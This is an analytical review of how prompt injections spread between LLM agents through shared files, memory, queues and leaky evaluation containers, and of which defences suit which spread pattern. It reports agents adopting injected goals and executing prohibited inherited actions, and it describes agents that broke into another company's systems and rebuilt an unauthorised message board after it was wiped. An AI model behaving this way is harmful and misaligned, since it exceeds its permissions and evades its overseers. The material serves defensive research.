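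In the smaller simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, all the assistants in a run used the same model. An assistant that read an infected file adopted the injected goal 69% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna, 76% with Kimi-K2.6, 94% with GPT-OSS-120B and 100% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The search for an attack that would spread took 109 test runs against GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 against Luna, but the attack it found against Luna also worked in new simulations with new goals. An attacker needs to do that search only once and can use the result on every agent that runs the model.

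A mix of models can produce both of the statistical illusions that distort human data. If some teams run Luna and others run DeepSeek, the agents with many infected teammates will mostly be in the DeepSeek teams, which looks like reinforcement. Sorting the same agents by contact number can hide real reinforcement. With equal numbers of each model, about 85% of agents adopt at the first contact, and all the remaining agents run Luna. Even if a second contact raised Luna's rate from 69% to 80%, the pooled rate would still fall from about 85% to 80%.

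In the larger simulations, among 286 infected assistants that had not started with a poisoned file, 256 (90%) had read no file known to be infected before the one that infected them. Another 17 assistants read at least one infected file and never adopted the injected instructions. These counts suggest that roughly 84% of the 303 assistants adopted at their first recorded contact, and that 30 of the 47 that did not (64%) adopted later.

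The mix of models could explain the drop from 84% to 64%, which looks like saturation, because 15 of the 17 agents that never adopted ran Luna. The 64% is also not the probability of adopting after a repeat contact, because some of the 47 agents had several later contacts and others may have had none. The 90% is more useful because it shows that most of these infections did not need a second contact, though it measures timing and so can't rule out that a second contact would have been more effective.

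In the main version of the attack, an outside service run by the attacker helped these assistants by restoring the full text in each new file. In tests on DeepSeek-V4-Flash without that service, the attack fully infected only 21% of assistants. The main obstacle was the first step, since the poisoned file fully infected at least one assistant in only 38% of runs. After that, the spread weakened mostly because carriers left the instruction out of what they wrote.

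Agents that share a model can also act alike without influencing each other, which can look like contagion. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face used an unauthorised message board. Wu and colleagues cite an outside investigation that counted roughly 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents may have told others where the board was through a hidden channel. Agents with the same model and similar tasks may also have found it separately, or their tasks may have contained the same clue. Wu and colleagues point out that we can't tell which of these happened just from the fact that the agents ended up on the same board.

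### Copies that look like separate sources

When an agent adopts an injected instruction and restates it in shared memory, the next agent to read that memory finds two texts that appear to have different authors. If the reader then adopts the instruction, an analyst who counts authors will see adoption after contact with several sources, which looks like complex contagion in Centola and Macy's sense. If the apparent agreement also influenced the reader, the reinforcement is real, even though both texts came from one web page.

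In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) set up a line of agents running GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read a poisoned document, and the others refined its output. Each agent saw either all the messages or only the part of the history that its predecessors passed on. Self-copying instructions succeeded about 20% less often with the partial histories, because a single resisting agent could break the chain. If four hand-overs each work 95% of the time, all four succeed only 81% of the time.

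When agents share a full message history, an agent that resists an injected instruction no longer protects the ones after it, since they can read the earlier messages themselves. The instruction may not need to copy itself to spread. In Lee and Tiwari's comparison, a version that did not copy itself did better than the self-copying one at data theft in larger groups when the full history was shared. With partial histories, the non-copying version rarely got past the second agent. Agents with a shared history repeatedly read the same source, plus any copies other agents add, instead of each receiving the instruction through a different contact. The comparison doesn't show how much the copies contributed beyond the original.

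In another simulation, groups of 10 to 50 agents chatted in random pairs and retrieved three memories at a time. The infection spread to every agent when the memory system rated the instruction as highly important, but died out after about three turns when it did not.

Stored copies can gain authority that the original never had. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes research on "manufactured corroboration", in which copies and summaries appear to confirm one another. In another study it covers, stored notes sometimes expressed a user's claim more confidently than the user had, and editing the notes made the agent rely on them less. Material derived from a text can also keep having an effect after the original is removed. In the survey's example of an agent that learned new skills from its old ones, removing the harmful original skills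 recovered little of the lost performance, while also removing everything derived from them recovered more.

*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) comes closest to measuring the extra persuasion. Three agents running GPT-5.4-nano debated multiple-choice questions, with access to records of problems the team had solved. A malicious teammate helped solve an earlier problem correctly but slipped a false claim about a future question into the record. Ahn and Chang then tested the team with the poisoned record alone, with a malicious teammate making the claim in the debate, and with both. The table shows how often the team switched from a correct answer to the attacker's. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the rate expected if the record and the teammate had independent effects.

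| Question set and memory system | Record alone | Teammate alone | Both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (reasoning), basic | 22.9% | 3.6% | 32.5% | 25.7% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions), basic | 60.2% | 18.1% | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| MedMCQA (medicine), basic | 49.3% | 11.9% | 79.1% | 55.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, selective | 9.9% | 2.5% | 22.2% | 12.2% |
| TruthfulQA, selective | 13.9% | 25.3% | 34.2% | 35.7% |
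| MedMCQA, selective | 18.4% | 10.5% | 39.5% | 27.0% |

With the basic memory, the record alone was far more persuasive than the teammate alone. This compares one kind of contact with another, so it doesn't show reinforcement. Ahn and Chang attribute the difference to the record appearing to be part of the team's own successful experience. The number of copies may also have contributed, since the attacker could plant the claim in up to three earlier tasks and the team read up to three records at once.

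The second effect does look like reinforcement. In five of the six rows, the record and the teammate together succeeded more often than independent effects would predict. Differences between questions should have had the opposite effect, because either attack alone would corrupt the easiest questions. Most of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but the 24-point gap for medical questions with the basic memory probably isn't.

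There are two reasons for caution. The teammate explicitly told the others that the record applied, so it drew their attention to the first contact as well as adding a second. The malicious agent also took part in the debate. If the team settles on the majority answer, the record may persuade one honest agent and the malicious agent may supply the second vote. The team would then show reinforcement even if no individual agent did.

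### How queues multiply contacts

Shared memory stores text where agents can find it. A message queue delivers text to agents, so its delivery rules determine how many contacts one message produces.

A work queue delivers each message to one available agent, while a broadcast system sends every subscriber a copy. One poisoned message broadcast to ten agents therefore reproduces the ten-agent example exactly; in a work queue it would normally reach only one. Some systems, such as Apache Kafka, combine the two. Kafka keeps messages in a log that several groups of agents can read separately, and each message normally goes to one agent in each group. A group can also reread old messages.

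A message broadcast to a group of agents can trigger more messages. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) tested group messaging in which all agents received messages in the same order, but this did not control the order of their replies. By default the agents tried to answer everything, so messages multiplied as groups grew, and one agent kept asking for information that another had already supplied. If the original message contained an injected instruction, every reply that quoted the instruction would be another contact with the same source.

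Even a work queue can deliver a message more than once. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. The queue gives a message to one worker and hides it from the others.
2. The worker finishes the job and confirms it, and the queue deletes the message.
3. If no confirmation arrives in time, the queue assumes that the worker failed and delivers the message again, often to a different worker.

A worker may finish the job and crash before confirming, or the confirmation may get lost. The queue can't distinguish these cases from a real failure, so its designers must risk either losing messages or repeating them. Many choose to risk repeats, which is called *at-least-once delivery*. The standard queues in Amazon's Simple Queue Service work this way and hide a message for 30 seconds by default, although developers can choose a longer period. If an agent takes several minutes over a job and the default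 is unchanged, a second agent could receive the message while the first is still working on it.

When a queue retries a message, first contacts with several agents can be mistaken for repeated contact with one. If an agent notices an injected instruction and abandons the job without confirming it, the queue gives the message to another agent, and continues until some agent finishes the job or the message reaches a retry limit. With five deliveries and an independent 20% chance each time, the instruction succeeds 67% of the time. A log might then show that the message succeeded "at the fifth attempt", although five different agents each had a first contact. If the agents share a model that always responds to this text in the same way, five deliveries are no more likely to succeed than one.

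Duplicates can also look like reinforcement. Suppose each reading has an independent 20% chance of success. When the system is quiet, agents read each message once and 20% of messages succeed. When it is busy, jobs run past their time limits and agents read each message twice, so 36% succeed. If an outbreak makes the system busy, messages will seem to become more effective as adopters become more common. An analyst who counted readings instead of messages would find a 20% success rate throughout.

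Some queues try to remove duplicates, usually by matching message identifiers or content within a short period. An adopter that rewrites the instruction and posts it as a new message gets past both checks. Other systems, such as RabbitMQ, mark messages they have delivered before, but the agent sees the mark only if the surrounding software includes it in the agent's context.

### Channels between supposedly separate runs

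Researchers often treat runs as independent because each has its own task and its own container, an isolated environment for running software. In September 2026, Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab checked this assumption by examining 14 ways of deploying agents for evaluation, using 15 public code repositories, and running five tests of their own.

With the default settings of the coding agent mini-SWE-agent, two containers joined the same network, and researchers transferred three freshly made markers from one to the other using only the tools an agent would have. The same kind of transfer failed in Harbor, a system that gave each run its own network. Runs of a web-browsing test could share accounts and a database, and one scoring system let a later attempt overwrite files from an earlier one.

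In the audit's container test, the researchers gave the receiving side the sender's address, and no language model took part. The result shows that text could pass between the runs, but not that agents would find the route or use it. Still, a researcher who counts only the messages that agents are supposed to exchange may miss some contacts, which need not look like messages. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026), attacks passed between sessions through database records, structured files and written notes, with success rates from 59.5% to 68.3% depending on the type of attack.

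Wu and colleagues then tested what an agent does when it inherits unsafe work. In each of 20 scenarios, the agent received either a normal task, a direct request to do something prohibited, or a half-finished job whose next step was the prohibited action, with only the instruction to continue. The researchers counted only prohibited actions that the agent carried out.

| Model | Normal task | Direct request | Inherited job |
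|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The inherited job contained the same prohibited request, along with earlier tool results and a fully written next action. No agent had refused it before, so the higher rates come from how a single contact was presented, not from repetition. Similarly, the false claim in Ahn and Chang's team records was more persuasive when it appeared as part of past work than when a teammate asserted it.

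DeepSeek never carried out the prohibited action when given only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the inherited work, but did so 85% of the time when given all of it. The complete version added the finished action, ready to run, which would make a graph of harm against the amount of text look like a threshold even if the amount itself didn't matter. With GLM-5.3-Flash, all six harmful results from partial histories came when the cut-off happened to leave a complete tool request in place. DeepSeek's zeros don't show resistance, since it never completed the job safely in those tests and instead ran out of time or left it unresolved.

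A modified model with weakened refusals wrote the unsafe histories, so naturally occurring ones might have less effect. Each model attempted each scenario only once under each condition, and zero failures in 20 normal tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The benchmark covers one hand-over and doesn't test whether the receiving agent would pass the unsafe plan on.

### Is a stored entry one contact or many?

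Suppose 1,000 agents each read an injected instruction in shared memory during their first session, and 200 adopt it. The adopters write three reworded copies into the memory. In the second session, the other 800 agents have the original and all three copies in their context, and 400 of them adopt the instruction. These events can be interpreted in three ways.

| What counts as a contact | First contact | Later contacts | Apparent verdict |
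|---|---|---|---|
| A session in which the agent reads the instruction | 20% | 50% | Reinforcement |
| Each text containing the instruction | 20% | about 16% per text | Saturation |
| Each independent source | 60% over both sessions | None took place | One source is enough |

In the second row, if the four texts acted independently, each would need a chance of 1 − 0.5^(1/4), or about 16%, of converting an agent for half of the remaining agents to convert. That is less than the original achieved alone. Mønsted and colleagues faced the same problem with their Twitter bots, because the data looked like saturation when counted by tweet and like reinforcement when counted by bot.

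If a contact is one *occasion* on which an agent reads the instruction, the first row applies. But the second contact in this example differs from the first because the agents read four texts instead of one. The rise from 20% to 50% could mean that the first reading made them more receptive, or that the four texts together would have persuaded them even without the earlier contact.

The choice of how to count contacts matters just as much for the studies of shared memory. The agent in *MURMUR* reads the attacker's message at every turn, so counting turns gives dozens of contacts when there may have been only one adoption, near the start. An agent that retrieves 23 copies in *Zombie Agents* has had one contact if we count occasions, 23 if we count texts, and none if we count new sources. The infections in *Share-Borne AI Virus* are less ambiguous, because most of the assistants adopted the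 injected instructions after reading their first infected file, which is a first contact by all three counts.

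## Experiments that would separate the explanations, and containment under each

An experiment would settle most of the doubts about what counts as a contact if it randomly assigned how often an agent reads an instruction, who appears to have sent it, how it is worded and what the agent remembers. None of the studies described so far varied all four.

### A harmless marker

The experiment can use the supplier report again. An agent reads one colleague's note per session and then writes a section of the report. Some notes contain a harmless instruction that the user never gave, such as to end each section with the number of suppliers it names. The agent has to work out that number, so an agent that only quotes the note doesn't count as an adopter. With Wang's planted codes, an experimenter could not tell quoting from adoption.

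Each agent has one, two or four contacts with the instruction. For agents with more than one, chance also decides three other things:

- **Sender:** the later notes come from the same colleague or from different ones.
- **Wording:** the later notes repeat the instruction exactly or reword it.
- **Memory:** the agent keeps its record of earlier sessions, or the software wipes it.

A wiped agent can't know who wrote the earlier note, so the sender matters only when memory is kept. That leaves six conditions.

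The experiment needs a control for timing, because Rashidi found that injections succeed mostly at the start of a run. A comparison group should read an ordinary note first and the marker instruction second. Its adoption rate is the probability that an agent adopts the instruction on first contact, measured at the same point in the run when the other agents encounter it a second time.

An experimenter can wipe an agent's memory, which isn't possible with human subjects. Agents still uninfected after the first contact tend to be more resistant, so the experimenter should wait until then to choose at random whose memory to wipe. Both groups are then equally resistant, and any difference between them comes from memory.

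Finally, ten agents that read the same text may provide little more information than two independent ones, so each agent in a condition should get its own wording, with the same set of wordings in every condition. Telling a 10% chance of adoption from a 20% chance would then take about 200 non-adopters per condition. If a fifth of agents adopt at the first contact, each condition would need to start with about 250 agents, and six conditions would need about 1,500.

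### What each explanation predicts

The invented figures below show the pattern to look for. In every column, 20% of agents adopt at the first contact. The first six rows give the chance that a remaining agent adopts at the second contact.

| Condition | Independent contacts | Reinforcement | Saturation | Common source | Mixed agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory wiped, same text | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
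| Memory wiped, reworded | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Memory kept, same text, same sender | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Memory kept, same text, new sender | 20% | 40% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Memory kept, reworded, same sender | 20% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Memory kept, reworded, new sender | 20% | 40% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| *Adopted after four contacts in the sixth condition* | 59% | 83% | 42% | 59% | 20% |

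Reinforcement here means that a remembered contact with a different sender doubles the chance of adoption, and saturation means that any remembered contact halves it. In the common-source column, one wording in five works on every agent and the rest work on none. In the last column, one agent in five adopts the instruction regardless of wording, and the others never adopt it.

The rows with wiped memory are the most useful. If the chance of infection falls even though the agent remembers nothing, the agent can't have grown wary. Rewording the instruction then shows whether the text or the agent caused the fall. A rise that appears only with new senders is complex contagion in Centola and Macy's sense, while a rise with the same sender would mean that familiarity is enough. The totals in the last row are less useful because independent contacts and a common source both give 59%.

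Real results would probably fall between the values in the columns. For instance, a 12% chance in the first row would suggest that the text or the agent partly determines the outcome.

Two additions to the experiment would deal with shared memory. In the earlier example, half of the remaining agents adopted an instruction after finding the original and three copies in their second session. The experimenter could show the same four texts to agents that had resisted once and then had their memory wiped. If half of them adopt too, remembering the first reading made no difference. The experimenter could also use a label to tell some agents that all the copies come from one web page. If the label removes the reinforcement, the agents had mistaken the copies for independent agreement.

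A stray formatting rule is easier for an agent to accept than an order to send files to a stranger, so the rates would not carry over to serious attacks, and the pattern might not either. Adding a second marker that contradicts one of the user's stated preferences would make the test harder without doing any damage.

### Clues in the order of adoption

It is too late to run a randomised experiment on a past outbreak, but logs may show which agents adopted the injected instruction and when. Cencetti, Contreras and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks*, use the order of adoption to classify the type of contagion in a single outbreak. In simple contagion, well-connected members of the network tend to adopt early because they have more neighbours to catch it from. If members instead adopt only after a set fraction of their neighbours have, well-connected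 members need more neighbours to adopt first and may adopt late.

Researchers simulated contagions on nine real networks, including a workplace, a hospital and several schools. Given one threshold outbreak and one of another kind in the workplace, they could tell which was which 95% of the time from the correlation between members' number of links and the order in which they adopted. A fuller classifier also used membership in groups of three, to detect contagion in which two carriers jointly convert a third member. With outbreaks from all nine networks combined, it distinguished correctly among simple, threshold and group contagion 84% of the time. Accuracy stayed above 70% when only a random fifth of the members were visible, but fell more when only the earliest adoptions were known.

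The method depends on thresholds being fractions of an agent's neighbours. If agents instead need a fixed number of adopting neighbours, well-connected agents are likely to adopt early under both kinds of contagion. Shamsaddini and Rahimian (2025), in *Extended Persistent Homology Distinguishes Simple and Complex Contagions with High Accuracy*, tested fixed-number thresholds, with occasional adoption below them. On a network absent from the training data, the correlation identified the type of contagion correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own measure was correct at least 90% of the time. It uses closed loops in the network and how far apart in time their members adopt, because reinforcement tends to spread through short, local loops. Complex contagion was hard to detect at thresholds of seven or more, because most adoptions then happened below the threshold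 and looked like simple contagion.

Both methods learned from simulations with known rules, and neither has a category for a common source. If every agent reads one shared board, the order of adoption may mostly reflect who opened the board first, but the classifier would still label the outbreak simple or complex. An investigator would need to rule out a common source first, and then a mixture of agents, using the test by Tang and colleagues.

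### Fixed partners and reshuffled ones

An experimenter who controls who talks to whom can also test whether it matters that agents keep the same neighbours. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed networks with networks rewired before every interaction. Rewiring gave each agent new partners but the same number of links, so neighbours could not build up similar histories.

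The simulated agents played a naming game, in which two agents score points if they choose the same word from a pair. The simulations used response probabilities extracted from four language models, and each agent remembered its last five interactions. Across 42 combinations of model and word pair, agents typically reached agreement 14% sooner with rewiring. But when agents based on a Llama model chose between "young" and "old", agreement depended on keeping the same neighbours. These agents always settled on one word on two kinds of sparse fixed network, but never did with rewiring.

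The same comparison could help with injected instructions if the experimenter checks the direction of the effect. Suppose 1% of agents carry an instruction, and each of the remaining agents has four partners and hears from one of them in each of ten rounds. The table shows how many agents adopt the instruction from these carriers alone.

| Rule for adoption | Fixed partners | Reshuffled partners |
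|---|---|---|
| Each contact has an independent 20% chance | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Two contacts always succeed, one never does | 3.0% | 0.4% |

Reshuffling partners distributes the contacts over more agents, which helps an injected instruction spread if one contact is enough to pass it on. Keeping partners fixed concentrates the contacts on fewer agents, which helps the instruction spread if two contacts are necessary. However, most repeat contacts between fixed partners come from a single partner, so this test detects reinforcement by repetition but provides little evidence on the effect of agreement between sources.

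Passaro and colleagues also measured how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn an established word. On their most uneven network, the median critical mass was 3% when the stubborn agents occupied the best-connected positions (the hubs), 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest links. These figures concern conventions, not injected instructions. An agent in the naming game gains by matching its partners, so we should expect a critical mass. An agent may obey a planted instruction even if no other agent does. Passaro and colleagues draw a similar contrast, since their stubborn agents compromise neither the other agents nor the content of messages.

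### Which defence suits which explanation

The next table uses the invented figures to show how three defences would work. Each agent reads the same text four times, each time under a different colleague's name, and keeps its memory between readings. The entries give the share of agents that adopt the instruction.

| Explanation | No defence | Chance per contact halved | At most two contacts | Copies marked as one source |
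|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contacts | 59% | 34% | 36% | 59% |
| Reinforcement | 83% | 54% | 52% | 59% |
| Saturation | 42% | 23% | 28% | 42% |
| Common source | 20% | 10% | 20% | 20% |

Lowering the chance that each contact converts an agent helps under every explanation, so it is the safest choice for an operator who doesn't know which explanation is right. Limiting repeats does nothing against a common source, meaning a single text that all the agents read. Such a text converts either all of them or none, so the best defence is to remove it before any agent reads it.

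### Lower the chance and cut links

If contacts are independent, an outbreak dies out once R, the average number of other agents each carrier converts, falls below one. A carrier that reaches ten agents, each with a 20% chance of adopting, converts two on average. Cutting its reach to four agents, or the chance of adoption to 8%, lowers R to 0.8. In the epidemic model of Wu and colleagues, when R is below one, an outbreak that starts with one carrier reaches an average of 1/(1 − R) agents in total, which is five when R is 0.8 and two when it is 0.5.

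In the larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the transmissions. The three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. Screening what the most widely read assistants write should therefore limit the spread more than cutting links at random. The defence G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of agents that it flags as suspicious. On three sets of prompt injections tested in *INFA-Guard* (2026), G-Safeguard reduced the share of GPT-4o-mini agents that misbehaved from 59% to 32%, from 41% to 18% and from 18% to 7%.

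Lowering the chance that an instruction spreads at each contact usually means making agents more suspicious, which may make them cooperate less well. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, using seven agents that ran a simulated chemistry laboratory. Each agent had a message queue, and the attacker sent one agent an instruction intended to wreck the equipment. The researchers ran 36 simulations per defence for each of five OpenAI models. Separately, they tested whether agents with the same defences would still accept odd but harmless requests.

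Two of the defences were safety instructions. The other two were "vaccines", false memories of having handled a malicious message safely. The passive versions involved only refusing, while the active ones also involved countering the spread, for example by warning colleagues.

| Defence | Runs in which the attack failed | Harmless odd requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
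| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the laboratory safer but greatly reduced cooperation. With one version of GPT-4o, active instructions cut acceptance of harmless requests from 92% to 17%. The active vaccine gave the best protection with no measurable loss of cooperation. The average does not show that GPT-4o-mini failed in half its runs with or without the passive vaccine.

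The vaccines also give evidence about the effect of a remembered refusal, because they gave agents a memory of resisting a different attack. The attack under test then succeeded less often. The improvement from the passive vaccine is small enough to be chance, but the improvement from the active one probably isn't. This suggests saturation when the memory includes a sound response, although the agents' warnings to one another may explain part of the improvement.

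The models date from 2024 and the attacks were simple, so the size of the trade-off may have changed. Accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of teamwork. The short warning that nearly stopped the spread in the chain of meetings would need the same test before anyone could say it avoids the trade-off.

Restricting what agents can do also has drawbacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates Progent, a defence that sets permissions for an agent's tools. Attacks succeeded only about 3–4% of the time on average. But under attack, the share of tasks that agents completed fell from 48% to 21% in a Slack workplace and from 56% to 29% in an office suite, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

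### Limit repeats and false agreement

If reinforcement drives the spread, software can remove repeated messages and group copies under their original source, so that agents see three notes from one web page as one claim. Since agents mostly pass on reworded versions, as they did in the study by Peigné and colleagues, the software has to record where each note's content came from instead of matching exact text.

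Exact matching can help the attacker. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) describes this problem in systems that generate several answers and choose the most common one. Suppose three of five answers are correct but worded differently, and two repeat the attacker's claim in identical words. A vote on exact wording selects the attacker's claim, because it gets two votes and each correct answer gets only one. If the system first groups the answers by meaning, the correct answer wins three to two.

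### Clean and label the shared store

Sharma's main defence protects a persistent memory that many users share. The server cryptographically signs every legitimate entry and ignores unsigned entries. This cut the success rate of unsigned injections from 93–100% to zero. However, a signature shows only that an entry came through the normal route, so if an agent adopts an instruction from a web page and saves it, the saved copy will be properly signed.

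For signed entries, Sharma adds random sampling. The system retrieves 20 entries, answers the question five times using five randomly chosen entries each time, and takes the majority verdict. A single planted entry has a 25% chance of appearing in each sample. Even if it corrupts every answer based on a sample that includes it, it corrupts at least three of the five only 10.4% of the time. The measured attack success rate was 8.0%.

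Copies of a planted entry quickly weaken this protection. With three planted entries among the 20, the same calculation gives a worst case of 68%. An adopter could therefore defeat the sampling by repeatedly saving reworded versions, unless the store treats them as one entry.

Cleaning the store also comes too late for agents that have already read it. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, tested this in a smart-home service where an assistant read a device schedule with one corrupted entry. Blocking the entry before the assistant read it prevented every bad lamp command. Blocking it 15 seconds after the assistant started work let through 13 bad commands per run, as many as doing nothing. Cutting the flagged agent's future links, as G-Safeguard does, still let through 11 per run.

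Stopping all device commands protected the lamps but also shut down an unrelated agent that was working properly. Zhan and colleagues instead recorded what each agent had read and blocked only the actions that the corrupted entry could have influenced. No bad commands got through after the alert, and the unrelated agent kept working. But the assistant itself either stopped or kept giving users answers based on the bad schedule. The method needs something else to raise the alert, and the test involved a corrupted entry rather than an injected instruction.

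Cleaning has to cover both agents and files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* points out that resetting an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak while infected files are still circulating, because another infected file can reinfect the assistant. Deleting the shared files may not be enough either. Zhan and colleagues recall that in the July 2026 OpenAI incident, staff halted the experiments and wiped the repository that agents were using as a message board, but newly started agents built another within two days.

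Filtering what agents save could stop some copies from being stored. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier that looked for instructions from someone other than the user flagged every infected memory from the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions.

Such mistakes may not show up in ordinary performance figures. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four memory defences on conversations that contained no attacks. None caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the tests could have missed a loss of a few percentage points, and all four together increased token use by only 4.5%. Yet a filter that checked memories as the agent retrieved them withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and an audit found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled removals. The check on where text came from never removed anything, because the data set treated every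 message as the user's own. Its drawbacks in a store that mixes text from users, web pages and other agents are therefore still unknown.
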